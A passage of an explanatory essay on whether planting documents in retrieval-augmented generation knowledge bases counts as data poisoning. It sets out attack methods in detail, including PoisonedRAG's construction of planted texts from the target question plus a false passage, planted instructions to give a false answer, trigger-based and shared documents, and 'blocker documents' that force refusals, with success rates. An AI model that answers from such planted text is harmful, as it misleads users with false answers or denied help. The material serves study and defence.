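# Planted documents in retrieval-augmented generation: are they data poisoning?

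## Background: retrieval, learning from context, and the two classic attacks

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component finds for that question. The documents come from a knowledge base, such as a company's private files or a web search engine's index. Without them, the model has only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Changing a document is faster and cheaper than changing the weights, which explains much of RAG's appeal. But anyone who can put a text where the search component will find it has some influence over the answer.

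*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack on such systems. In 42 of them, the attacker's first step is to place malicious content in the knowledge base. That step requires no access to the model or the user's question, although some of the 42 attacks also tamper with one or the other. Much of this literature calls planting such content "poisoning", a term that comes from attacks on training data, although planting a document does not by itself lead to any training.

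### How a RAG system answers a question

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under this name, and current systems still follow the outline of their design. Their knowledge base was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network, the document encoder, turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the passage's content. It did this once, ahead of time. When a question arrives, another network turns the question into a vector of the same length. The retriever then scores passages by the inner product of the two vectors: multiply the numbers position by position and add up the results. The k passages with the highest scores, the "top k", go to the language model together with the question. (An approximate search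 finds the best scores without computing all 21 million.)

Real vectors have hundreds of positions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone asks when the town museum opens on Sundays, and the query encoder turns the question into (0.9, 0.4). The knowledge base holds three pages:

| Page | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 on Sundays. | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 |
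| The museum café serves lunch from noon. | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.63 + 0.08 = 0.71 |
| Buses run every 20 minutes on Sundays. | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42 |

With k = 2, the museum page and the café page enter the context, meaning all the text that the model reads before it answers, and the model answers "10". An attacker then adds a page that gives the opening time as 2 p.m., with the vector (0.9, 0.5). Its score is 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.01, so it ranks first and the café page drops out. The context now contains two opening times. Two such pages would have taken both places and pushed out the true page as well. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes this kind of displacement. The planted text only has to resemble the question closely, and it needs no hidden command.

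How the model combines the documents varies. Lewis and colleagues paired the question with each retrieved passage separately and then averaged over the passages, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

p(answer | q) ≈ Σ p(d | q) · p(answer | q, d), summed over the top k passages d.

In the pipeline that Xu and colleagues describe, the system instead formats the selected evidence into a prompt for the model. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some retrievers match keywords rather than vectors, and that others are commercial search engines. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) lists later additions that make retrieval more elaborate, including hybrids of keyword and vector search, automatic rewording of the question, and a reranker, which is a further model that reads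 the question and a candidate document together and scores the pair. All of these change how documents are ranked, but the text still comes from whoever wrote the documents.

Lewis and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the whole index of passages, without retraining the model. They presented this as an advantage, which it is for an honest operator.

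### Learning from context

Language models can adapt to material in their context while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye", the model supplies the French word without being told that the task is translation. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the ability roughly as learning a task from a few demonstrations, and contrasts it with supervised training, which updates the model's parameters. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) calls the two "in-context" and "in-weights" learning.

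But a retrieved document seldom looks like a list of worked examples. The museum page, for instance, states a fact. On the narrow definition, most of what happens in a RAG system would therefore not count as in-context learning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider definition, under which some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions. Their minimal case is a memory task in which a model receives a piece of information and has to reproduce it after a delay. Carrying "10" from the museum page into the answer qualifies under this definition.

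Lampinen and colleagues define learning from context so widely that it includes working out which noun the word "it" refers to. A sceptic could accept that RAG involves learning in this sense but doubt that we can conclude anything from this about how similar RAG is to training. Even labelled examples are a less clear case of learning than they seem. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed accurately although the answers in their examples were random. The examples may often have prompted the models to use a skill from training and taught them little that was new. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism behind in-context learning is unsettled.

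A developer can combine retrieval with in-context learning in the narrow sense by keeping a large pool of labelled examples and having a retriever pick those nearest to each new input, instead of writing the demonstrations by hand. The retriever uses the same sort of vector similarity as in the museum case. According to *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, performance can range from almost random to comparable with the best systems, depending on the quality of the retrieved examples. The pool closely resembles a training set, except that no training takes place on it.

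### Two formulas

A short notation makes the comparison easier to handle. An ordinary trained model predicts

f(x; A(D)),

where D is the training dataset, A is the training procedure that turns D into weights, and x is the new input. A RAG system predicts

M(q, R(q; D)),

where q is the question, D is the knowledge base, R is the retriever that picks documents from D, and M is a language model with fixed weights.

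| | Trained model | RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| When the system reads D | During training, before x exists | Anew for each question |
| How much of D bears directly on one prediction | Potentially all of it, through the weights | The k documents that R returns |
| What a change in D requires before it takes effect | Another run of A, in full or in part | An update of the index |

Both expressions take a dataset and a new case and return a prediction. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) similarly observes that, on the surface, an in-context learner behaves like a standard learning algorithm. Its example is ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a straight line, which can be viewed as a function that takes a set of points and a new x and returns the predicted y. This description applies whether or not the fitted line is ever stored.

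However, the RAG system depends on two collections: D₀, the dataset a developer earlier used to train M's weights, and D, which the retriever searches. An attacker who plants a page changes D. The page doesn't affect D₀ unless a developer later collects it as training data.

### Poisoning and evasion

Security researchers had named two kinds of attack on f(x; A(D)) long before RAG systems existed. Data poisoning alters D so that the trained model misbehaves. Evasion alters x so that an already trained model errs on that input. Spam filters were early targets of both. For example, a filter might add up a weight for each word in a message, such as +3 for "lottery" and −2 for "meeting", and flag the message if the total is above zero.

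A poisoning attack targets the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts an example that Nelson and colleagues described in 2008. The attackers produce spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter trains on it. In the toy filter, the weight of "meeting" might rise from −2 to +1. Honest messages about meetings then land in the spam folder, and the filter soon becomes useless. Poisoning that degrades a model's performance in general is called "availability" poisoning, and the damage is usually visible in the model's ordinary accuracy figures.

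Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker wants errors on only a few chosen inputs and doesn't need the model to fail on the rest. An attacker who controls the labels can insert several mislabelled examples. If someone else assigns the labels, the attacker has to manipulate the examples' content, for instance by altering correctly labelled images until the model's internal representation of them is close to that of the target. The model then associates the target with the images' class.

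In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Gu and colleagues proposed the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned the association and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors don't fit neatly into either poisoning or evasion, because the attacker has to change both the training data, to create the association, and the later input, to activate it.

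An evader leaves the toy filter's weights unchanged. The word "lottery" contributes +3, but a spammer can add "meeting" twice to bring the total to −1, and the message goes through. Dalvi and colleagues demonstrated evasion of linear spam filters in 2004. In a later and better-known example, Eykholt and colleagues misled a road-sign recognition system by putting black and white stickers on signs. Evasion usually means tampering with one input at a time, but the definition doesn't require this. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found small "universal" perturbations, each of which causes errors when added to most images.

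Attacks with a chosen outcome are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted cases in which the attacker gets that outcome. The best-known figure for RAG comes from *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced the knowledge-corruption attack. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants documents meant to make the system give that answer. With five planted texts per target question in a knowledge base of millions of texts, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. That rate covers only the questions the attacker chose, not everything the system was asked.

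The rate also leaves out a lot when researchers use it to grade a defence. If a defence lowers the rate from 90 to 20 out of 100 questions, it may have stopped 70 attacks, or it may have stopped 75 and let through 5 that had previously failed. Stopping an attack also does not guarantee that the user receives the right answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes keeping four matched answers for every question so that researchers can see such changes individually.

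### Sorting attacks by time and by control

The spam examples show that an attack's outcome is a poor guide to its type. A lottery message can reach the inbox because someone corrupted the filter's training or worded the message cleverly. The user sees the same result, but the defenses differ. Against poisoning, a defender can clean the data before training, or train several models on separate parts of it and combine their predictions by vote. Cleaning the training data does not help against a cleverly worded message, but a defender can train the filter on hostile inputs with their correct labels, or add random noise to an input and take the most likely prediction.

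This is why Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by, among other things, the stage at which they happen and the capabilities they require. A defender can use the stage, training or deployment, to see when they can intervene, and the capability, such as control over training data, the model's parameters or the inputs at test time, to see which access to restrict. For a spam filter, sorting by either criterion gives mostly the same groups. An attacker who controls the training data attacks at training time, and one who controls only the message attacks at deployment. The backdoor requires control over both the training data and the message.

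Planting documents in a RAG system resembles both poisoning and evasion. Like a poisoner, the attacker tampers with a stored collection of data, often well before anyone asks the target question. But the model is already trained and its weights do not change. It reads the planted text at deployment, as it would an evader's input. NIST has a separate term, resource control, for this power over documents that a model will read at run time.

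*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines "data poisoning in RAG systems" as an attack through the contents of the knowledge base, and adds that the attacker modifies the parameters of neither the retriever nor the generator. Under the older definition, data poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. Either the knowledge base counts as training data, or the term has acquired a second meaning, and defences and guarantees proved for the original meaning may not apply to it. The RAG literature's use of the term therefore doesn't settle whether an attacker who changes D in M(q, R(q; D)) has changed training data or an input.

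## How a planted document takes over an answer

A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the model answers from it instead of the other documents. *PoisonedRAG* derives both requirements from a single optimisation problem. Its success rates were measured on models of its time, but later researchers still build on its design and use it to test defences.

In the researchers' running example, the target question is who the chief executive of OpenAI is, and the attacker's false answer is Tim Cook, who was then running Apple. The attacker can add a few texts per question to the knowledge base, but cannot read the texts already there, inspect the language model, or send it questions. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic whenever a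 developer uses a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default.

An attacker might get a text into the knowledge base by editing Wikipedia, putting up a fake news site for a web index to collect, or, as an insider, uploading files to a company's private store. The paper cites a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The experiments don't test getting a text in, because the researchers added the texts themselves. Their success rates therefore apply only once an attacker has done so.

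### Two conditions from one optimisation problem

Call the planted texts Γ, the target questions q₁ to qₙ and the attacker's answers a₁ to aₙ. With M for the language model and R for the retriever, as before, the attacker looks for the Γ that solves this problem:

maximise (1/n) Σ 1[M(qᵢ, Cᵢ) = aᵢ]

subject to Cᵢ = R(qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) for every i from 1 to n.

The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the first line is the attack success rate. The second line defines the context Cᵢ as the k documents the retriever picks from the enlarged knowledge base, since the attacker can't give documents to the model directly.

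Solving this directly is very hard. An attacker with access to the model could follow its gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Even then, computing them takes a lot of computing power for a model with billions of parameters, and the resulting text may not work on other models. The researchers therefore replace the problem with two conditions on each planted text p.

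The constraint requires p to be retrievable, meaning that it is in R(q; D ∪ Γ), the top k documents for the target question. Otherwise, p never enters the model's context. The objective is for p to be persuasive, meaning that the model gives the attacker's answer when p is the only document in its context, or M(q, {p}) = a. The researchers reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work among other documents. This is a heuristic, and the model may still base its answer on a genuine document in the same context.

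Retrievability is clearly necessary, but persuasiveness in this strict form is not, despite *PoisonedRAG*'s claim that both are. A planted text can also work by combining with genuine ones. *Prevented is Not Protected* includes a "split-knowledge" attack, in which the planted passage yields the false answer only together with legitimate passages from the corpus. For instance, a page might claim that the museum keeps its Monday hours on Sundays. The page gives no opening time itself, but it leads to a wrong one for Sunday when combined with a genuine page that lists Monday's hours.

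### Why each text has two parts

The two conditions can conflict. No text resembles a question more than the question itself, so an attacker who plants a bare copy of it can rely on the copy being retrieved, but it contains no answer. A story about Tim Cook's career would support the false answer but might rank below genuine pages about OpenAI's leadership. The researchers get around this by joining two pieces of text, p = s ⊕ i, where s is written for the retriever, i is written for the model, and ⊕ means placing one after the other.

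The attacker produces i first, using a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments). GPT-4 receives the question and the false answer and writes about 30 words that imply that answer. For the OpenAI question, it wrote a short news item in which Cook joins the company as chief executive in 2024. The attacker then gives a model only this passage and asks the target question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to a limit of 50 tries. The average was 1.2 to 2.7 queries per text, depending on the dataset. The attacker has to run this test on their own model, so the attack relies on different models drawing the same conclusion from a passage.

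For s, the black-box attacker uses the question itself. The finished text looks rather like an entry on a page of frequently asked questions. The white-box attacker can search for something better:

s = argmax over s′ of sim(E_Q(q), E_D(s′ ⊕ i)),

where E_Q and E_D are the retriever's encoders for questions and documents, and sim is the similarity score. The search starts from the question and swaps words using HotFlip, an existing method for crafting adversarial text. This step is evasion in the classic sense, with the retriever as the target. The result is partly gibberish, whereas the black-box text reads normally.

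### Five texts among millions

The researchers used three standard question-answering datasets. Natural Questions comes with 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, HotpotQA with 5,233,329 texts from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO with 8,841,823 texts from web pages. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the Contriever retriever returned the top five documents. The main answering model was Google's PaLM 2. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the chosen questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO.

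With PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rates ranged from 88% to 98%. Knowing the retriever's parameters did not raise the success rates, which were 97%, 94% and 90% in the white-box setting with PaLM 2. The researchers suspect that the white-box attack's word swaps sometimes damage a text's meaning, and that the question at the start of the black-box text also helps persuade the model.

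In these figures, an attack is successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output. When the researchers read the answers, the black-box success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Some of the difference came from the planted texts. GPT-4 had written a false passage set "in an alternate universe", and the answering model repeated the claim as fiction before naming the real composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*.

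The attack also had almost no effect on other questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. As with targeted poisoning of training data, overall accuracy figures would hardly reveal the attack.

Five texts make up about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions knowledge base (5 ÷ 2,681,473), but on average 4.8 of the 5 documents that the retriever returned for a target question were planted, or 96%. Retrieval therefore raised the share of planted text about 500,000-fold. Anyone who compares this attack with the poisoning of training data has to choose between the percentage of the knowledge base that the attacker had to add and the percentage of the retrieved documents that the attacker controlled.

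The second percentage matters a great deal for success. In a separate test on Natural Questions, the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five retrieved:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

This fits the headline success rate of 97%. If the retriever returned five planted texts for 80% of the questions and four for the other 20%, the average would be 4.8 and the expected success rate would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%. In the first column, one planted text among four genuine ones succeeded almost half the time, which is perhaps more striking. But "genuine" only means that the attacker didn't write them, and many documents in a typical top five are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

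The failures correspond to the two conditions. For a question about who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", the retriever returned both a planted text crediting John Newton and a genuine one naming William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix. In another case, a planted text was supposed to establish "sulfate ion" as the name of the acetate ion, but it also mentioned the usual name in passing, and GPT-3.5 answered with that.

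Attacks succeeded less often against more elaborate systems, but still more than half the time. Black-box attacks succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved documents before relying on them. Against an agent that decides what to search for and can search repeatedly, the rate was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. A larger knowledge base did not prevent the attack, because planted texts only have to outrank their closest competitors, however many unrelated texts there are. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia texts.

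### What happens when one condition is missing

The researchers also planted other kinds of text, always five per question. Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the share of the five retrieved documents that were planted.

| What the attacker plants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
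| Gibberish optimised for the retriever | 1% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 3% (97%) |
| Gibberish optimised for a language model | 2% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| The false passage alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| Question plus false passage | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

The first two rows show text that is retrieved but does little to persuade the model. The optimised gibberish comes from Zhong and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that an attacker with access to a retriever's parameters can construct meaningless strings that rank highly for a wide range of questions. Their attack targeted search and could not choose the answer. The third row uses strings made with an adapted version of GCG, a method for finding strings that push a model towards a chosen output, but the retriever never returned them.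 The 1% to 2% of attempts counted as successes in that row must therefore have other causes, such as the model making the desired mistake unaided. The success rates in the first two rows are barely higher.

The fourth row shows the results for false passages without the question in front. On Natural Questions, these passages took up only 2.4 of the five places on average, and success fell to 69%. On HotpotQA, they took up almost every place and the attack succeeded every time. The attack therefore has to meet both conditions, but it doesn't always need a separate piece of text for the retriever, because HotpotQA's false passages already resembled the questions closely enough.

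### Fewer documents, more questions, no answer

Later attacks rely on the same two conditions but differ in what the attacker has to know, how much they have to plant or what they want the model to do. Planting five texts for every question takes work and may attract attention, so some researchers have tried using a single document. With Phantom, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker also doesn't need to know the question. They optimise a document so that the retriever selects it whenever a question contains a certain trigger, such as a company's name, but not otherwise.

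Researchers often call this a backdoor attack, but it differs from BadNets because no one trains the retriever to associate the trigger with the document. Instead, the attacker searches for a text that the existing retriever already places close to questions containing the trigger. The attacker also doesn't have to insert the trigger into anyone's question, because users will type a suitable word on their own. TrojanRAG, from the same year, is a backdoor in the older sense because its attacker fine-tunes the retriever.

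Phantom's success depends heavily on how the retriever computes similarity. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested thirteen attacks under common conditions, with refusal as the goal for Phantom. It succeeded 0% of the time on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity and 97% when it used the inner product. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, while the inner product also depends on their lengths. In the museum example, the question's vector is (0.9, 0.4). Its inner product is 0.92 with the genuine page at (0.8, 0.5) and 1.8 with a planted text at (2, 0), so the planted text ranks first. By cosine similarity the genuine page ranks first, with 0.99 against 0.91. An attacker can therefore exploit the inner product by making a text's vector longer, even if it points in a worse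 direction. The black-box form of *PoisonedRAG* works with either measure, succeeding on Natural Questions 97% of the time with the inner product and 99% with cosine similarity.

CorruptRAG, a 2025 attack by several of the researchers behind the benchmark, is designed so that each planted text can succeed on its own. Each text again includes the target question, but its second part mentions both the correct answer and the false one. In one variant, a language model then rewrites this part to read like ordinary knowledge.

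How well a single ordinary false passage works depends on what counts as success. *Prevented is Not Protected* reran the original attack on HotpotQA with one planted text per question and Llama-3-8B as the answering model. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs, but another language model judged that only 35 clearly endorsed it and was uncertain about 9. The planted text doesn't account for all 60 either. In the same experiment, when the retriever had only clean documents to return, a cautionary instruction reduced the number of outputs containing the false answer by 13, so at least 13 of the 100 must have contained it without any planted text.

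Other research uses a small number of planted texts to attack many questions. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted 100 texts in knowledge bases of millions of texts and attacked between 500 and 2,000 questions at once, with success rates above 90%. At 2,000 questions, each planted text has to cover 20 on average. The original attack, with five texts per question, would have needed 10,000 texts.

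The method groups the questions by similarity and optimises one text per group to lie close to all its members. Ordinary clustering produces groups of very different sizes, and a text shared by a large group tends to fail for some of its questions, so Geng and colleagues devised a clustering method that keeps the groups similar in size. The attack assumes access to the retriever's parameters. A text shared by 20 questions can't contain a tailored false answer to each, such as the wrong name for a chief executive, so the attacker pursues one goal for all of them, such as a refusal or a link to a malicious website. This is still useful to a fraudster or a competitor.

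"Jamming" attacks, which Shafran and colleagues introduced in 2024, also aim to cause refusals. They plant "blocker documents" that make the system decline a question it could otherwise answer. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways of writing these documents. The attacker can include an explicit instruction to refuse, have a language model write a text that leads to a refusal, or revise a text repeatedly until the system's output approaches a chosen refusal. The last method requires feedback from the system, which the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* doesn't have. On Natural Questions, the three methods succeeded 85%, 87% and 59% of the time, respectively. Unlike a false answer, a refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing.

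Attacks on questions that the attacker can't list in advance are now common. Xu and colleagues place 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed in a category for such aggregate targets, although that count includes papers on extracting private data from a knowledge base.

### Success rates since 2024

In the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran the original attack with its original code and measured a success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the first paper. They used GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and excluded questions for which the system gave the false answer without an attack.

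Planted documents still made up 96% of those retrieved, so the weakness lay in the false passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote these as well as answering the questions, and it often failed to produce one that passed the rehearsal, even after the maximum number of tries. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages instead, success against the same answering model rose to 84%. Part of the decline therefore came from using a cheaper model to write the passages, not from better defences in the model under attack. The researchers estimated that running the attack on this dataset cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1. That difference is serious for a benchmark with 15 datasets but would hardly deter an attacker with a few questions in mind.

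What else the knowledge base contained made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues created expanded versions of each dataset by adding either 5 or 30 texts per target question that supported the correct answer. These are some of the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Original | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
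| Planted instruction, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Blocker documents composed by a model | 87% | 5% | 4% |

Correct texts work against both conditions because they take places in the top five and contradict the planted texts that remain. The contradiction seems to have a considerable effect. With five correct texts added, the original attack still filled 2.4 of the five places on average but succeeded only 11% of the time. In the earlier experiment, the false passages without a question filled the same number of places and succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is rough because the answering models differ, but the other documents in the context had also changed. For most questions in the original dataset, only one of the top five documents supported the correct answer. CorruptRAG filled slightly fewer places than the original attack,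 2.0 on average, but still succeeded half the time, which suggests that its individual texts are more persuasive.

But the expansion is artificial. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct texts, and the researchers put the target question at the start of each one, as an attacker would. An operator can't do this without knowing which questions an attacker will choose. The results are probably a fair guide for well-documented facts, which many pages state directly. They are little reassurance for obscure questions, where a planted page may have no correct pages to compete with. An attacker who faces more competition can also plant more texts.

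An attack's success also depends on the system's design. The FLARE method first drafts an answer without documents and retrieves some only if the model's confidence in the draft is low, so the planted texts often never reach the model. Attacks also did worse in conversations with several turns, where the system rewrote the user's last question in light of the earlier ones and the planted texts matched it less closely. Agents that retrieve past examples to guide their actions remained highly vulnerable.

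Zhang and colleagues also compared ten answering models, the newest from spring 2025. The original attack's success rate on the unexpanded Natural Questions ranged from 54% with GPT-4o to 76% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 69% with both DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. For the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG, the range was 79% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 95% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. More capable models were therefore not reliably safer. But all ten models are old by the standards of late 2026, and those that *Prevented is Not Protected* tested in 2026 date from 2024, so neither paper measures how often the attack succeeds against the leading models of 2026.

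## First view: planted documents poison a system that learns from its context

An attacker who plants a page in a RAG system changes D, the knowledge base, but not D₀, the model's original training data. Whether this is data poisoning depends on what makes something training data. One answer is that training data are the cases a system uses to work out how to treat new cases. If the documents in a context play that role, someone who corrupts them has corrupted training data. On this view, it matters little that the system reads them only when a question arrives and keeps nothing afterwards.

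The usual definition of data poisoning excludes planted documents because they arrive after training. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, place poisoning in the training phase and evasion in the test phase, when the model is already finished. But frequent retraining blurs this boundary. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter once a month on all its labelled mail, and an attacker slips in a mislabelled message. This is poisoning, and it would still be poisoning if the company retrained every night, every hour, or afresh for each incoming message. In the last case, the system reads its dataset when it needs a prediction, makes that one prediction and discards the trained filter. A model that learns from its context may be doing much the same thing with less computation. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*,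 similarly argues that the shorter the interval between training and prediction, the closer a regularly retrained model comes to one that reads live data.

The argument works only if models really learn from their context. Three of the theories researchers have proposed to explain in-context learning describe calculations that anyone would call learning if a separate program carried them out.

### Inferring a hidden concept

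In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from how language models are trained. A model predicts the next word of a document better if it works out early what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They call such a hidden property a "concept". In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". No ordinary biography reads like this, but the model can still infer the shared concept and continue with "Polish".

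For a finite list of concepts, the theory says that

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt).

Each example changes the second factor. Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to "nationality" and "occupation", and each honest example is ten times more probable under "nationality". After two honest examples, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of "nationality". If an attacker adds an example that is ten times more probable under "occupation", the odds drop to 10 to 1. The attacker's example changes the model's effective belief about its task without changing its weights.

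Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to dominate the model's predictions as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural joins between examples. The proof assumes that text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, except when all the training documents shared one concept or the prompts used concepts absent from training.

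The second failure suggests that the context helped the model select something it had already learned and taught it nothing new. Even if that falls short of training, an attacker doesn't need to teach the model a new ability to make it name the wrong chief executive or give the wrong opening time.

Later work has mostly extended this theory. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several more Bayesian accounts. It includes a finding that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can imitate a Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions they were not trained on. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that the earlier arguments were about toy domains and develops a Bayesian account for large models in practical use.

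### Fitting a small model inside a large one

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly measures the network's errors on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argue that a transformer can achieve the same effect in its forward pass, the single run from input to output, while its weights stay fixed.

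Their simplest case is a linear model that predicts y = Wx. Given N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The right-hand side no longer contains W. We can compute the model's prediction after one training step by taking the inner product of the new input with each example, multiplying it by that example's label, and adding up the results. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw information from other positions in its context, can do exactly this if we leave out its usual normalising step. Several layers in a row can carry out several training steps.

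This shows that a transformer could learn in this way, but not that any does. von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained single attention layers of this simplified kind on random regression tasks with ten examples each. After a rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had derived by hand. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved variant of it. In their derivation, they use the terms "training and in-context data interchangeably" because they take themselves to be proving the two equivalent, which is the first view applied to this setting.

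Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a related result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. They proved that a transformer can implement gradient descent and also ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that penalises large weights. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on sequences of 40 examples. On data without noise, its predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares and clearly further from those of a single step of gradient descent. In preliminary experiments, they could also read the fitted line's weights from the network's late layers. If that is right, the network builds a small trained model in its activations, the temporary values it computes while producing an answer. A corrupted example would then corrupt trained parameters fairly literally, although those parameters don't persist after the answer.

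This theory has met the most resistance of the three. Von Oswald and colleagues say their own findings are restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that such analyses depend on linear regression and on a special input format that joins each example's features and label. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) tested real language models and found that learning from context behaved differently from fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, across model sizes, datasets and numbers of examples. It also points out that the order of the examples affects the two differently.

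These results are evidence against gradient descent as an account of what large language models do. They are weaker evidence against the first view, which requires the model to learn from its context but not to use any particular algorithm. For example, attackers can poison a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and doesn't use gradient descent.

### A weighted vote over examples

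The formula for ŷ above is already a kind of vote, in which each example contributes its label in proportion to its similarity to the new case. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, build their theory on a normalised version:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity. They prove, under assumptions borrowed from Xie and colleagues, that Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches this formula as the number of examples grows.

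An attacker can manipulate such a vote. For example, a model has to classify the message "Meeting moved to Friday" from four labelled messages in its context, and the attacker adds an exact copy labelled "spam". The similarity scores are invented.

| Message in the context | Label | Similarity | Share of vote before | Share of vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting moved to Tuesday | honest | 4 | 50% | 31% |
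| Lunch on Friday? | honest | 2 | 25% | 15% |
| You have won the lottery | spam | 1 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Cheap loans today | spam | 1 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Meeting moved to Friday (planted) | spam | 5 | – | 38% |

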